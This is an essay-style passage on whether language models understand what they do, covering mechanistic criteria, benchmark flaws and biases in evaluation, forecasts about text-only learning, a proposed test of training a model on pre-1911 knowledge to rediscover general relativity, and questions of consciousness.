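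A model can also contain a good mechanism and still give a bad answer. Some models have a mechanism that checks whether an argument's form is valid, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible its sentences are can outweigh it. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague also found an accurate street map inside a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes, although the network's illegal turns had suggested that it lacked one. On detours and unusually long journeys, the network represented its position on the map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if it were at another intersection.

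On this view, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has a sound mechanism for the task, applies it correctly in that case, and the mechanism determines its answer. A mechanism is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task. It can combine several rough methods that are accurate together, like the two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59.

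Researchers who study a narrow task can use this criterion, but it is much less useful to the doctor, who cannot trace a model's activity. The tracing methods are also only approximate. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that developers could publish such evidence with each new model. Without it, the doctor can change details that should or should not affect the diagnosis and see whether the answer changes, but that is an ordinary test of behaviour.

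The criterion is also easier to meet than to fail, because a model may have several mechanisms that can do the same task. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections that could do a task on its own, they found several sets with little overlap. Finding that a model isn't using one sound mechanism therefore doesn't show that it isn't using another.

Queloz and Beckmann raise a further problem with relying on a model's track record. The doctor can't tell which past cases resemble this patient's without knowing what disease the patient has. But checking that a mechanism mirrors the causes of a disease also requires knowing those causes. The method worked for preeclampsia because doctors already knew its symptoms, and it would help least with diseases that medicine understands poorly.

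The criterion applies to people in principle, since human thinking also combines many processes. People who feel sure they understand a familiar device often find that they know only fragments when they try to explain it. Queloz and Beckmann think that a person's abilities to do a task, explain it and spot mistakes in it still go together fairly reliably, while a model's may not. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", then correctly said the two words do not rhyme. The difference is one of degree, because people who wrongly draw the path of a weight falling from a pendulum can still be good at placing a bucket to catch it. In practice, we trust a doctor because of her exams and years of supervised work, without examining her brain. That is reasonable only if the abilities those exams test go together with the ones she needs.

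Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) suggest instead that there are different kinds of understanding, in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. Human understanding needs little data and relies on compact models of cause and effect, like Newton's account of the planets. Language models rely on statistical correlations on a scale that no person could manage. If those correlations give a system the same or better abilities, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call them shortcuts. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible example of a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

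Their proposal avoids treating human understanding as the only kind, but it gives no way to tell which kind produced a particular answer. It also classifies whole systems, although people use both rules and resemblance, and a language model can contain both a general method for addition and a collection of rough heuristics. The mechanism-by-mechanism view is more useful for deciding whom or what to trust.

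### What an exam score shows

A student's good score on a medical exam is some evidence of how well they would answer other medical questions, because learning how diseases work is easier than memorizing every possible question when time and memory are limited. But the exam may have been in a model's training data, and the model can pick up thousands of cues that no student would notice.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which people and language models choose which of two statements fits an argument. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices are that car theft is a felony and that it is not. The language model BERT scored almost as well as people. Researchers later found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no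 longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

A model's failures can also mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classic test of theory of mind in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know what was inside. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. But when other researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors on his altered tests disappeared. Those errors apparently came from misjudging what people can see, which the test took for granted, rather than what they believe.

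*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking that ability. In one of the paper's examples, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

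A model may also need more time to find the right answer. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" after a few repetitions but reversed the order after more, with the same weights throughout.

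AI systems sometimes score poorly because the test is flawed. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which physicists from Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%.

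This kind of defence can go too far, because people can find an excuse for almost any failure. In one dispute, models solved letter puzzles about as well as people but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without a program to help. An excuse like this is worth taking seriously if removing the obstacle restores the ability, as it did in Lampinen's experiment.

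People should have to meet the same standard as AI systems. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, a linguist may blame a person's grammatical mistake on inattention but treat a model's mistake as proof that it has not learned the rule.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method that differs from the human one must be less general, however well it works. Bennett comes close to this when he discounts GPT-4's right answers because it reaches them differently than people do. But he also expects the difference to cause failures in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test whether it does.

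A model and people may get the same score without thinking alike. Shah and colleagues set out further requirements for treating a model as an explanation of human thought. The task has to make equivalent demands on the model and on people. Researchers have to state in advance which feature of the model's output corresponds to which human measure, for example that surprisal corresponds to reading time. The model should match people on the particular contrasts the experiment was designed to test, as well as on average. Researchers should then compare it with other models to find out which features of its design or training the match depends on.

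### Forecasts from how models learn

If learning from text alone imposes a limit, it should be possible to predict what models will fail to do. Several writers have tried.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: a system that learned only from text could not help someone facing a bear | Chatbots give sensible advice, though many have also learned from images |
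| 2022 | Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun: a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Still untested, because leading models also learn from images and rewards |
| By 2023 | Some AI researchers: "Scale is all you need" | Models became far more capable, but developers also changed how they train them |
| 2023 | Mitchell and Krakauer: language models will do best where stored knowledge matters most, and people where knowledge is limited and causes are clear | Has mostly held so far |
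| January 2026 | Zahavy: language models can work out the consequences of new physical assumptions but cannot find the assumptions | Models have proved major theorems, but the claim about physics is still open |

The table lists a few well-known forecasts, so counting the successes on each side would prove little. It does show why forecasts about what text can teach were a poor guide to what AI would do. Browning and LeCun wrote, in a passage that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, that a system trained on language alone would fall short even if trained "until the heat death of the universe". But developers added images, tools and reinforcement learning, so the forecast could still be true of a kind of system that the leading companies no longer build.

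Mitchell and Krakauer's forecast fits the mathematical results fairly well. In the Chinese-language report *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who also worked on the orbit study, calls the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions of its own, but he notes that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The network in the orbit study, which learned only from planets' positions, did not find the law of gravity.

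AI may be starting to contribute to new physical theories. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity among the results that AI helped produce in ten days of November 2026. If that framework survives testing, it will be evidence against any forecast that only people will produce new physical theories. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

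### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing for original discovery by training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected AGI some time after 2030. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since shortened this to two to three years. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, because solving other people's isn't enough.

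Researchers have already built models for tests of this kind. Zhang describes Machina Mirabilis, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, and its output often just imitated the phrasing of old books. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about the lift, the step that Zahavy thinks a language model could not take by itself.

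These failures are weak evidence about what language models can do in principle, because so little old text is available. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 270 times as many tokens. Old text is also harder to learn from. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) found that ordinary machine transcriptions of old books were only 30% as useful for training as transcriptions made by people, and that a simple clean-up raised this to 70%.

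Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. When they tested whether it could write short computer programs after reading a few examples, it managed only very simple ones. In its best example, it was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. Developing a theory of gravity would be far harder, but GPT-3's predecessors were also unimpressive at programming.

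A success would also be hard to interpret, because modern facts get into old collections through misdated texts and through introductions and footnotes added later. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that tests a model on 2,344 historical events from before and after its cutoff, but acknowledges that such checks cannot rule out leaks. Further training can also leak modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a present-day Claude model to score talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, so talkie learned partly from the scores of a model trained on modern physics.

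The choice of year also matters, because a complete collection from 1911 would already contain Einstein's idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. A system taking Hassabis's test would then have to develop that idea into a theory, which is an enormous task but doesn't require Zahavy's jump.

*The Einstein Test* proposes a more careful design. Developers would first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and supply a collection of everything known before it. This would stop developers from preparing a system specifically for general relativity, though someone would still have to remove every trace of later knowledge.

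Passing the test would be strong evidence that a system can make major discoveries, but it would not show whether the system had simulated a falling observer or reached the result another way. Failing would show much less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, even though they understood physics.

### Consciousness and moral status

Some people have inferred from what language models can do that they might have experiences. Mitchell and Krakauer mention an AI researcher who found Google's LaMDA so convincing in conversation that he thought such systems were "making strides toward consciousness". His argument assumes that humanlike conversation is evidence of experience. Critics reject that assumption, citing the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that people believed understood them.

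Evidence of an inner world model would answer part of this criticism, because the argument for experience would no longer rely on fluent text alone. But that argument would still need the premise that a system with the right internal organisation has experiences. Harnad could not accept a world model as proof of experience, since he thinks even his robot test could not prove it.

The kind of world model may also matter. Mitchell and Krakauer say that people's concepts include models of their own internal states and of a self. They are writing about understanding, not consciousness, but anyone who thinks consciousness requires a self-model would need to find one in an AI system before calling it conscious. Othello-GPT's model of the board isn't a self-model, since it represents the discs and whose turn it is but nothing about the network.

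Queloz and Beckmann define understanding by the mechanisms that produce reliable answers, so a model could meet their definition whether or not it experiences anything. None of these arguments shows that a model has moral status. That would also require identifying which experiences or abilities give a system interests that people ought to respect, and showing that the model has them.
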